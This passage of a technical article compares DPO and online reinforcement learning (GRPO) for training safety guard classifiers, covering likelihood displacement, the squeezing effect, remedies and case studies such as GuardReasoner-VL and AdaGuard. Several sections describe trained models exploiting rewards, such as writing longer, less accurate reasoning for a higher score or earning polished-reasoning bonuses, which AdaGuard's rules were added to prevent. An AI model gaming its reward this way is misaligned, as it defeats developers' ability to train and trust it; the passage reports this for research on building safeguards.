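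In both results "unsafe" has gone from 0.6 times to five times as likely as "borderline", so the margin is log(5/0.6), or 2.12, and the losses are identical. But in the displaced result "unsafe" has lost probability and the guard classifies the prompt as safe. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives the limiting case, in which the DPO loss is zero although the preferred answer has probability 0.2 and a third answer has 0.8.

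If training could adjust each label's score separately, a DPO step would raise the score of "unsafe", lower that of "borderline" by the same amount and leave that of "safe" unchanged, as intended. In a real network, the labels' scores all depend on the same internal representation of the prompt, so a step can also change the score of "safe".

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur with one prompt and one-token answers. Their prompts were statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The table gives the preferred token's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

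| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
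| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other spellings of the right answer, such as "yes" with a leading space. When the tokens had similar meanings, some of it went to the opposite answer. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped SFT, so neither the DPO loss nor the SFT stage can be the only cause. The results show that this can happen, but they are the worst points from training on a single prompt, so they don't show how often it happens in a guard trained on thousands of pairs.

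DPO can lower the probability of the correct verdict because of how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the input into a hidden vector, and each token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Whatever the two vectors share cancels out, and every other token's score rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with the remaining difference.

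On a simplified scale of agreement, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The step from "Never" to "No" is towards agreement, so it raises the probability of "Yes" more than that of "No".

A guard with three levels of severity has the same structure. Suppose "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe" lie at −1, 0 and +1, and a pair prefers "borderline" to "unsafe". Starting from the probabilities in the first table, a margin of 2 would give "safe" 0.73, "borderline" 0.25 and "unsafe" 0.02. The chosen label loses half its probability because the update shifts the guard past "borderline" towards "safe". On this scale, preferring "unsafe" to "borderline" would lower "safe", so the first example needs a less orderly arrangement of the labels. The calculation ignores changes to the label vectors, which directly favour the chosen label. Still, it suggests that developers of guards with a middle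 level should monitor the pairs in which that level is the chosen answer.

### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's hidden vectors at each position where it predicts a token of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

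```
CHES  =  ⟨ H_w, H_l ⟩  −  ‖ H_w ‖²
```

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement.

They tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat preference dataset, with each group centred on a different percentile of the score. The chosen answers gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups and, as predicted, lost more of it as the score rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

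In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one. Capital One's pairs with long, badly formatted rejected answers may therefore be riskier than the obvious differences between the chosen and rejected answers suggest.

Razin and colleagues also used DPO to train chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and for over 70% of the requests both were refusals. Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. The nearest equivalent for a guard is a pair whose two explanations reach the same verdict, as in Capital One's marketing example. GuardReasoner and DT-Guard avoid most such pairs by pairing correct rollouts with incorrect ones.

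When two answers differ only in a final one-token verdict, the model predicts every token, including the verdict, from the same preceding text in both. H_w and H_l are then equal and the CHES score is zero, the highest possible score for two sums of equal norm. But the score is zero both for "Yes" against "No" and for "No" against "Never", so it can't separate harmless pairs from dangerous ones. The shared text cancels out of the margin, so whether the correct verdict loses probability depends on the one-token geometry.

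The prediction therefore depends on the output format:

- **Two labels and no other permitted output:** a positive margin always makes the correct label more likely.
- **Two labels and an unrestricted vocabulary:** the correct label can lose probability, most plausibly to its own spelling variants.
- **Three or more labels:** the correct label can lose probability to a wrong but valid label.
- **Reasoning before the verdict:** even a two-label guard can become less likely to reach the correct verdict, because training may favour other lines of reasoning that end in the wrong one.

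### Where the probability goes

In the last case, the result depends on which reasoning gains probability. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability towards the model's most likely answer. They call this the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's log-probability by gradient descent raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

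Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for "safe", 0.09 for "unsafe" and 0.01 for "borderline", and one large training step is aimed only at lowering "borderline". With a step size of 1, "safe" rises to 0.96 and "unsafe" falls to 0.04, less than half its original probability.

DPO on bare labels cancels this effect because it also pushes the chosen label up. Pushing "unsafe" up in the same step raises its probability to 0.21. When the answers are two different explanations, the upward and downward pushes apply after different preceding text, so they no longer cancel exactly.

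Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two chat datasets. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both and unrelated text. During DPO, every type of answer they tracked lost probability. The log-probability of the model's most likely token, summed over every position of the chosen answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger rise than SFT had produced for the chosen answers.

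Squeezing concentrates probability on a reasoning guard's most likely reasoning, which helps if that reasoning leads to the right verdict. But if the guard usually accepts a request for a bomb recipe because it is said to be for a film script, squeezing could make that mistake more common. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already unlikely, so the risk should be lower for responses sampled from the guard itself than for analyses written by other models, as in ReasoningShield.

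Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to include the rejected answers in SFT, so that they were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with the ordinary method when ChatGPT was the judge and 60% when Claude was. For a guard, this remedy would mean first training it to argue for wrong verdicts. Sampling the rejected answers from the guard itself has much the same effect without that risk.

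### Later findings

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that displacement is common but gives several explanations for it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that the preferred answer can lose probability because it is similar to the rejected one. In its training curves, the probability of the preferred answer rises slowly at first and then falls, while that of the rejected answer falls throughout.

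*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) instead attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and recommends an optimiser that avoids them. These accounts are compatible, since training on a pair can lower the probability of the correct verdict either because the two answers are too alike or because the rejected one is already too unlikely.

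Displacement does not always happen. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO must lower the likelihood of the chosen answers, because the average change in log-probability over answers sampled from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, which can't be positive. But this average covers all sampled answers, while GuardReasoner's chosen answers are only the correct rollouts. Their log-probability can rise while that of the incorrect rollouts falls by more. In Razin and colleagues' low-scoring pairs, the chosen answers did become more likely.

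*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found a more helpful spillover, in which close paraphrases of the preferred answer also became more likely after one training step on a single pair. A single pair can change the verdict of a guard that writes reasoning only if this spillover occurs.

### GuardReasoner's added SFT loss

The most common safeguard is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer:

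```
total loss  =  DPO loss  −  λ · log π_θ(y_w|x)
```

The added SFT loss grows without limit as the chosen answer's probability approaches zero. In the first example, the displaced result lowers the DPO loss by 0.10 but raises the SFT loss by 0.18. Any λ above 0.55 would therefore give that result a higher total loss than no training.

Liu and colleagues gave the SFT term a weight of λ = 2 when training GuardReasoner, to reduce what they call model collapse. They report that the DPO loss fell and performance rose during this stage, which suggests that no serious collapse occurred. Their ablation has no run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether the term was necessary.

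With β at 0.01, an SFT weight of 2 is very large. DPO initially pushes up the chosen rollout's log-probability with a strength of β/2, or 0.005. In the paper, the SFT loss is a sum over tokens, which would make its push 400 times as strong. If the code instead averages over the roughly 260 tokens of an answer, as training software often does, the SFT push is 2/260, or about 0.008, which is still 1.5 times DPO's. GuardReasoner's "DPO" stage was therefore largely further SFT on correct rollouts, which makes it even harder to credit the preference loss with the gain of up to one point.

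The SFT term also has drawbacks. It trains the guard to repeat the whole chosen rollout, including any bad reasoning that happened to reach the right label. If the label is wrong, it reinforces the wrong verdict more strongly than DPO alone would. If λ is large, the SFT term can outweigh the comparison between the answers. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested weights from 0.01 to 0.5 on a chat model and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. The best weight for a guard could differ, but a developer should at least compare several.

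### Other remedies

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The DPO survey by Liu and colleagues lists it among the main responses to displacement, alongside the SFT term that the Llama developers used. It replaces the margin m with

```
m  −  λ · max( 0,  log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ) )
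```

In the displaced result, the chosen label's log-probability has fallen by 0.18, so λ has to exceed about 12 before the penalty outweighs the margin of 2.12. Unlike an SFT term, the penalty is zero when the chosen label's probability hasn't fallen, so it doesn't interfere with DPO's separation of the labels. But it only discourages a drop below the starting probability. If "unsafe" stays at 0.30 while "safe" rises to 0.67, the penalty is zero and the verdict is still wrong.

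Filtering removes the troublesome pairs instead of changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term, which only prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. A guard developer may have too little data for this. Five per cent of the 8B GuardReasoner's 15,000 pairs would be 750, and 5% of ReasoningShield's 2,642 would be about 130. Pairs with similar answers may also be the ones that teach a guard where the boundary lies, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that they can contain useful information even when they don't suit a margin-based loss. Removing only the pairs whose two answers reach the same verdict would be a less drastic first step.

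The simplest remedy for label-only guards is to restrict the output to valid labels. The developer computes probabilities over only the permitted labels, in training and in use, so spelling variants can't receive any probability. With two labels, this solves the problem completely and makes up for the DPO loss having no penalty on invalid tokens. It doesn't help with the three-label example, where the probability went to a valid label, or with reasoning that drifts towards the wrong verdict.

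With three labels, a developer can also pair the correct label with each wrong one. If "unsafe" becomes more likely relative to both "safe" and "borderline", its own probability must rise. But a lower total loss doesn't guarantee that both comparisons improve. At β = 0.1, the displaced result has a combined loss of 1.36 on the two pairs, slightly below the initial 1.39, even though "unsafe" has become less likely relative to "safe". The developer therefore has to check that each margin is positive.

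Two proposals from 2026 try to keep probability from shifting to an answer outside the pair. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the pair's total likelihood constant. In the example, "borderline" and "unsafe" would keep their combined probability of 0.80, so the same margin would give "unsafe" 0.67 and leave "safe" at 0.20. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the reference model's most likely answer, which should counter squeezing. For a guard, that penalty would make sense only when the most likely answer has the wrong verdict.

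For a label-only guard, restricting the output and including a preference pair for every wrong label seems like the best starting point. A reasoning guard needs a method that also protects the text before the verdict, and adding a small SFT term is the easiest option to try.

### What to log during training

The DPO loss and the margin can't reveal displacement, so a developer needs to log other quantities on held-out data, starting before the first DPO step.

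Developers should track the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately. If both fall, the margin is growing through displacement. For a guard that writes explanations, it helps to track the verdict and the reasoning separately too, because the reasoning's log-probability may fall only because the guard now words its explanations differently. A rise in log-probability does not prove success, since according to the DPO survey, higher likelihood often fails to improve performance.

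The rate of invalid outputs shows whether probability is going to text that the surrounding system can't use. The developer has to measure it with unrestricted decoding, because forcing the guard to choose a valid label would hide the problem. Counting spelling variants separately also helps, because a simple parser can repair " Yes" but not a missing verdict.

Recall for each class shows whether probability is going to a wrong but valid label. On a balanced test set with three labels, recall might rise from 85% to 95% for "safe" and from 90% to 95% for "unsafe", but fall from 80% to 65% for "borderline". Overall accuracy would stay at 85% despite the extra errors on borderline prompts.

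## Fixed pairs compared with online reinforcement learning

If a classifier starts making a new kind of error during DPO, the existing pairs may contain nothing that corrects it. GuardReasoner's pairs, for example, contain mistakes that its SFT models made before DPO began. Suppose those pairs teach the guard to flag bomb recipes presented as film scripts, and it then starts to flag harmless thrillers as well. No rejected answer contains that mistake, because the SFT models did not make it. DPO also continues to lower the probability of old errors that the guard may no longer make.

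Online reinforcement learning samples fresh answers from the current model, so a new error gets a low reward as soon as the guard makes it on a training input. Recent guards use a version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The guard writes a group of rollouts for each input, a reward function scores them, and each rollout gets an advantage:

```
advantage  =  ( reward − group's average reward ) / group's standard deviation
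```

Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.58 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.73. If all 16 get the same reward, the guard learns nothing from that input. GRPO therefore learns from inputs with mixed verdicts, as GuardReasoner's DPO stage does, but identifies them as training proceeds.

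### Evidence from chat and code

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of fresh sampling by using the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. The offline runs trained on fixed answers, while the online runs trained on their own current answers, ranked by a preference model fitted to the same fixed data. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters, and most of the trained models had 770 million parameters. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four chat and summarisation datasets.

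One possible reason online training works better than training on fixed pairs is that it covers more varied answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little on three of the four datasets. The same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, so the model benefited from seeing each pair while it was still likely to write similar answers. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the pairs can be slightly out of date.

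Offline training also worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model than when both came from a much better model. This supports sampling pairs from the guard itself, as GuardReasoner and DT-Guard do, over using analyses by larger models.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older online method that trains an additional model to predict future reward. They trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of safety and helpfulness preferences.

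| Training | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 55.4 |
| Extra SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8 |
| As above, without pairs whose answers have the same safety label | 95.8 |
| Four rounds of DPO on fresh answers | 99.9 |
| SFT, then PPO | 99.5 |

Most of the initial safety gap between DPO and PPO came from the starting model and the choice of pairs. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe greatly improved safety, which supports removing same-verdict pairs from guard data. But it also made the model less helpful, and after four rounds of DPO the model was still much less helpful than one trained with PPO.

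Their code experiments are closer to a guard's task in one respect, because test cases can check a program much as a label checks a verdict. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments. Repeated DPO reached only 3.2%. These results are a serious warning about using DPO for long answers, but a guard's analysis is usually much shorter than a program and leads to one of a few verdicts.

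PPO's results also depended heavily on the training setup. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, basic PPO lowered the same model's score from 38.6% after SFT to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A developer who skips those adjustments could easily conclude that online training doesn't work.

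### Coverage of answers and inputs

*The Importance of Online Data* gives a precise definition of coverage, meaning how well the training data include the answers that the trained model will give. If μ is the distribution of answers in the dataset, it covers a model π when

```
π(y|x) / μ(y|x)  ≤  C      for every input x and answer y
```

A large C means the model can favour answers that rarely appear in the data. The paper proves that DPO needs a bound of this kind for every model that training could produce. Online RLHF needs it only for models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, provided that rewards are bounded. This is because online RLHF calculates its KL penalty on newly generated answers, so it penalises drift towards answers outside the data, while DPO evaluates only the answers in the data.

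When a guard outputs only one of two labels, the preference pairs cover every possible answer. Every pair contains both labels, so each label makes up half of the answers and C is at most 2. When the guard also writes out its reasoning, any single analysis is so unlikely under the SFT model that C could exceed 10²⁴, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

The same paper proposes a partial remedy, which adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled answers to the DPO loss on fixed pairs. On a summarisation task with three random seeds, the penalty raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For a reasoning guard, the penalty could limit drift without anyone judging the new analyses, but the guard wouldn't learn from it which new verdicts were wrong.

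Online training with GRPO samples new answers to the prompts already in its dataset, so it doesn't broaden the range of inputs. If no training prompt hides a bomb request inside a spreadsheet formula, neither DPO nor GRPO directly teaches the guard to recognise such a request. The developer has to find or generate prompts like this, which can then be used with either method.

Complete coverage of answers doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves this with an example, restated here for a guard. Suppose the rewards are 3 for "unsafe", 2 for "borderline" and 1 for "safe", and the three labels start with equal probability. The model has only one adjustable parameter, and increasing it raises the score of "borderline" and lowers that of "unsafe" by the same amount. If nearly all the pairs compare "borderline" with "safe", DPO will increase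 this parameter. Increasing it by 0.5 would lower the probability of "unsafe" from 33% to 19% and the average reward from 2.00 to 1.88. RLHF would decrease the parameter, because it optimises the average reward directly.

A large network is much more flexible than this. Comparing the correct label with every wrong label equally often would also fix the problem in the example. With two labels, the imbalance can arise only between different inputs, where SFT involves a similar compromise.

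### Why label-only guards gain little from online training

Fresh sampling loses most of its advantage when the answer is one of two labels. If the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, the average reward is the probability of the correct label. The developer can calculate this from the model's output, so sampling labels only adds noise.

GRPO also gives confident mistakes less weight than SFT. If p is the probability of the correct label, GRPO's average gradient with respect to the log-odds is the square root of p(1 − p) for large groups of rollouts, compared with 1 − p for SFT. The table also shows that DPO weights all pairs equally at its first step.

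| Probability of the correct label | SFT | DPO, β = 0.1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The learning rate can change the size of the values in each column, but not the pattern within it. GRPO learns most from inputs where the guard is undecided. It may learn even less from confident mistakes than the table suggests, because when p is 0.01, a group of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no correct answer.

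Tang and colleagues also found that their offline models ranked 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs correctly, while their online models stayed below about 50% but wrote better answers. A label-only guard mainly has to rank two known answers, which the offline models did well. A reasoning guard has to write an analysis that leads to the right verdict, so the evidence for online training is more relevant to it.

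A program can also use the label to reward a reasoning guard, by checking whether the guard's verdict matches it. Chat developers usually have to train a reward model instead, and in experiments by Tang and colleagues, training against an imperfect one for too long eventually made answers worse. A guard developer can avoid that problem by using the label, but wrong labels and bad reasoning that reaches the right verdict remain problems, as they are for DPO.

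### GuardReasoner-VL

Liu and colleagues moved from DPO to GRPO when they built GuardReasoner-VL, which judges text, images or both. They listed offline training as a weakness of existing guards. After SFT on 123,000 examples with reasoning, they sampled four rollouts per example and kept only inputs on which all four were wrong. They joined some of these inputs in pairs and labelled the result harmful if either part was harmful. For example, a request for a cake recipe followed by one for a bomb recipe would be harmful. These combined inputs made up 20% of the 12,000 examples used for GRPO.

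The original GuardReasoner discarded inputs with no correct rollout, while DT-Guard sends them to extra SFT. GRPO can use many of them because it takes 16 rollouts each time. If the guard has a 10% chance of a correct verdict, at least one of the 16 will be correct 81% of the time, but this falls to 15% if the guard has a 1% chance. Like DT-Guard's extra SFT, GRPO tends to pick up mislabelled inputs this way, and for these GRPO rewards the wrong verdict.

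The reward combines the verdicts on the user's prompt and the chat model's reply with the length of the reasoning:

```
s       =  format × ( prompt verdict + reply verdict ) / 2
reward  =  ( s − 1 ) / min( length, c )²
```

Each verdict counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and "format" is 0 if the program can't parse the answer. The length runs from 0 to 1. The reward is zero when both verdicts are correct, however long the reasoning. When the guard makes a mistake, longer reasoning reduces the penalty, up to the cut-off c. This is meant to encourage the guard to reason longer about inputs it gets wrong.

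With c at 1, the guard can score higher by writing a longer, less accurate answer. An answer of half the maximum length with one correct verdict scores −2, while a full-length answer with two wrong verdicts scores −1. A second version, with c at 1/6, removes this incentive beyond a sixth of the maximum length. For the 7-billion-parameter guard, it shortened the average answer from 208 to 180 tokens and lowered F1 from 78.3 to 77.2.

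Liu and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, so the proof that online RLHF needs less coverage than DPO does not apply directly. In their ablation, F1 fell when they removed the combined inputs, the length term or the gradually tightening limit on update size. The ablation has no DPO run, so it can't show whether GRPO was the better choice.

On text benchmarks, the DPO-trained GuardReasoner 8B scores slightly higher than the newer, 7-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL, with an F1 of 81.1 against 79.9 on prompts and 81.2 against 79.4 on replies. These scores aren't enough to tell whether fixed pairs or online reinforcement learning works better, because GuardReasoner-VL also starts from a different base model and trains on only half of the text data, along with images.

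### AdaGuard

Capital One has also moved from DPO to GRPO. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's AdaGuard, which reads an input and a list of policies that an operator can change at any time. It gives a separate verdict for each policy. In automatic mode, it also decides which policies need written reasoning. The team tested each stage in this mode on policies absent from the training data.

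| Stage | Gemma 4 E4B: F1 | Policies with reasoning (%) | Nemotron Nano 4B: F1 | Policies with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.8 | 21.9 | 26.8 | 56.2 |
| After SFT | 76.5 | 0.4 | 46.3 | 0 |
| After GRPO | 80.1 | 31.8 | 64.5 | 36.3 |

GRPO added 3.6 points for Gemma and 18.2 for Nemotron, much more than the roughly one point gained from GuardReasoner's DPO stage. However, GRPO used a separate set of examples with more policies per input and a slightly larger share of difficult ones. The guard had also almost stopped reasoning after SFT. Forcing the Gemma model to reason at that stage raised F1 on difficult policies by 7 to 9 points, so some of GRPO's gain may come from restoring the reasoning. A fairer comparison would train the same SFT model separately with DPO and GRPO on GRPO's set of examples, then test all three models with reasoning switched on.

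AdaGuard's reward depends on how the current model performs without reasoning, which would be hard to reproduce with fixed pairs. When the guard chooses to reason about a policy, the training program also samples a verdict without reasoning from the current model. Reasoning that corrects a wrong verdict receives a reward of 1.5, while reasoning that makes a correct verdict wrong receives a penalty of 1.25. If the verdict on an easy policy is correct either way, reasoning receives 0.8, less than the 1.0 for correctly skipping it. A developer could pair short and long answers to train the same behaviour with DPO, but those pairs would become outdated as the guard learned to judge more policies without reasoning.

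Without this comparison, the guard was reasoning about nearly every policy by around step 60 of GRPO. All four versions of the reward gave F1 scores within about two points of each other, so the comparison's main benefit was shorter output. Near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the Gemma guard's reasoned verdicts and made about 17% wrong, a net gain of about six percentage points, which is small given the length of the reasoning.

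The reward also needed two rules to stop the model from exploiting it. A 120-billion-parameter judge rates the quality of the reasoning, and its rating can raise or lower the reward by half. Polished but unnecessary reasoning on an easy policy could therefore earn 1.2 (0.8 × 1.5), more than correctly skipping the reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't let the judge increase the reward in such cases, nor do they let well-written reasoning reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict. A reward that only checked the label would need neither rule, but it would not improve the reasoning or limit its length.

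### Cost and control

Online training does not necessarily require more sampling than DPO. Liu and colleagues had to generate about 492,000 rollouts to select the difficult inputs for GuardReasoner-VL, while one GRPO pass over the 12,000 examples requires about 192,000. A DPO developer who searches a whole dataset for mixed rollouts needs a similar amount of sampling to select examples. AdaGuard's training requires more computation because it uses extra verdicts and a large judge.

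The larger practical difference is that online training must alternate between generating answers and updating the model. This requires more complicated software, and people can't check the answers before the guard learns from them. With fixed pairs, a developer can correct labels, remove misleading explanations and rerun the same data to find out what went wrong. Capital One's first guard relied on this kind of checking.

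Recent developers use different methods. The Qwen team chose plain SFT, Ant Group chose DPO and Capital One now uses GRPO. The GuardReasoner and Capital One teams both moved from DPO to GRPO, which suggests that experienced developers see advantages in online training. However, neither team's published comparison of training stages includes DPO on the data used for GRPO, so these comparisons don't measure those advantages.

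### Repeated rounds of DPO

A developer can also refresh the pairs between rounds of DPO. After each round, the guard generates new rollouts, a program compares the verdicts with the labels, and the mixed inputs provide the next pairs. Tang and colleagues point out that an offline method with a repeatedly updated dataset is effectively online. They found that light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that a few refreshes might capture much of the benefit. GuardTrace-VL used a limited version of this in its second round, which added some of the guard's own errors.

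In Xu and colleagues' experiments, four rounds of DPO matched PPO on safety, and the first two brought nearly all of the improvement. But on APPS, repeated DPO scored below SFT at all three model sizes, even though feedback from the test cases was almost perfect. A guard's classification task looks more like the safety experiment, but that experiment measured a chat model's answers, not its ability to classify them.

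Judge models are a closer precedent. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduces EvalPlanner, which writes a plan for evaluating an answer, carries it out and gives a verdict. In each round, the current model samples several plans and evaluations, and training favours those that reach the correct verdict over those that don't. EvalPlanner achieved competitive results with as few as 5,000 synthetic pairs.

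In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge with online reinforcement learning. They turned both checkable and open-ended prompts into judgement tasks with a known correct verdict, so they had a reward like the one available to guard developers. Comparing J1's scores with EvalPlanner's would not isolate the effect of online training, because EvalPlanner has a fixed division between planning and evaluation, while J1 learned for itself to outline criteria and write reference answers. Whitehouse and colleagues' ablation of offline and online training recipes is a more suitable test, although it concerns judges, not safety policies.

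Repeated DPO also requires choosing a reference model for each round. Xu and colleagues replaced it with the latest model after each round. This resets every margin to zero, so the new pairs again start with equal weight, but the loss no longer measures the total distance from the original SFT model. Three rounds that each add 10 to a margin change it by 30 in total, even if each round looks moderate. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep the SFT model for comparison and retest the guard on earlier inputs after every round.
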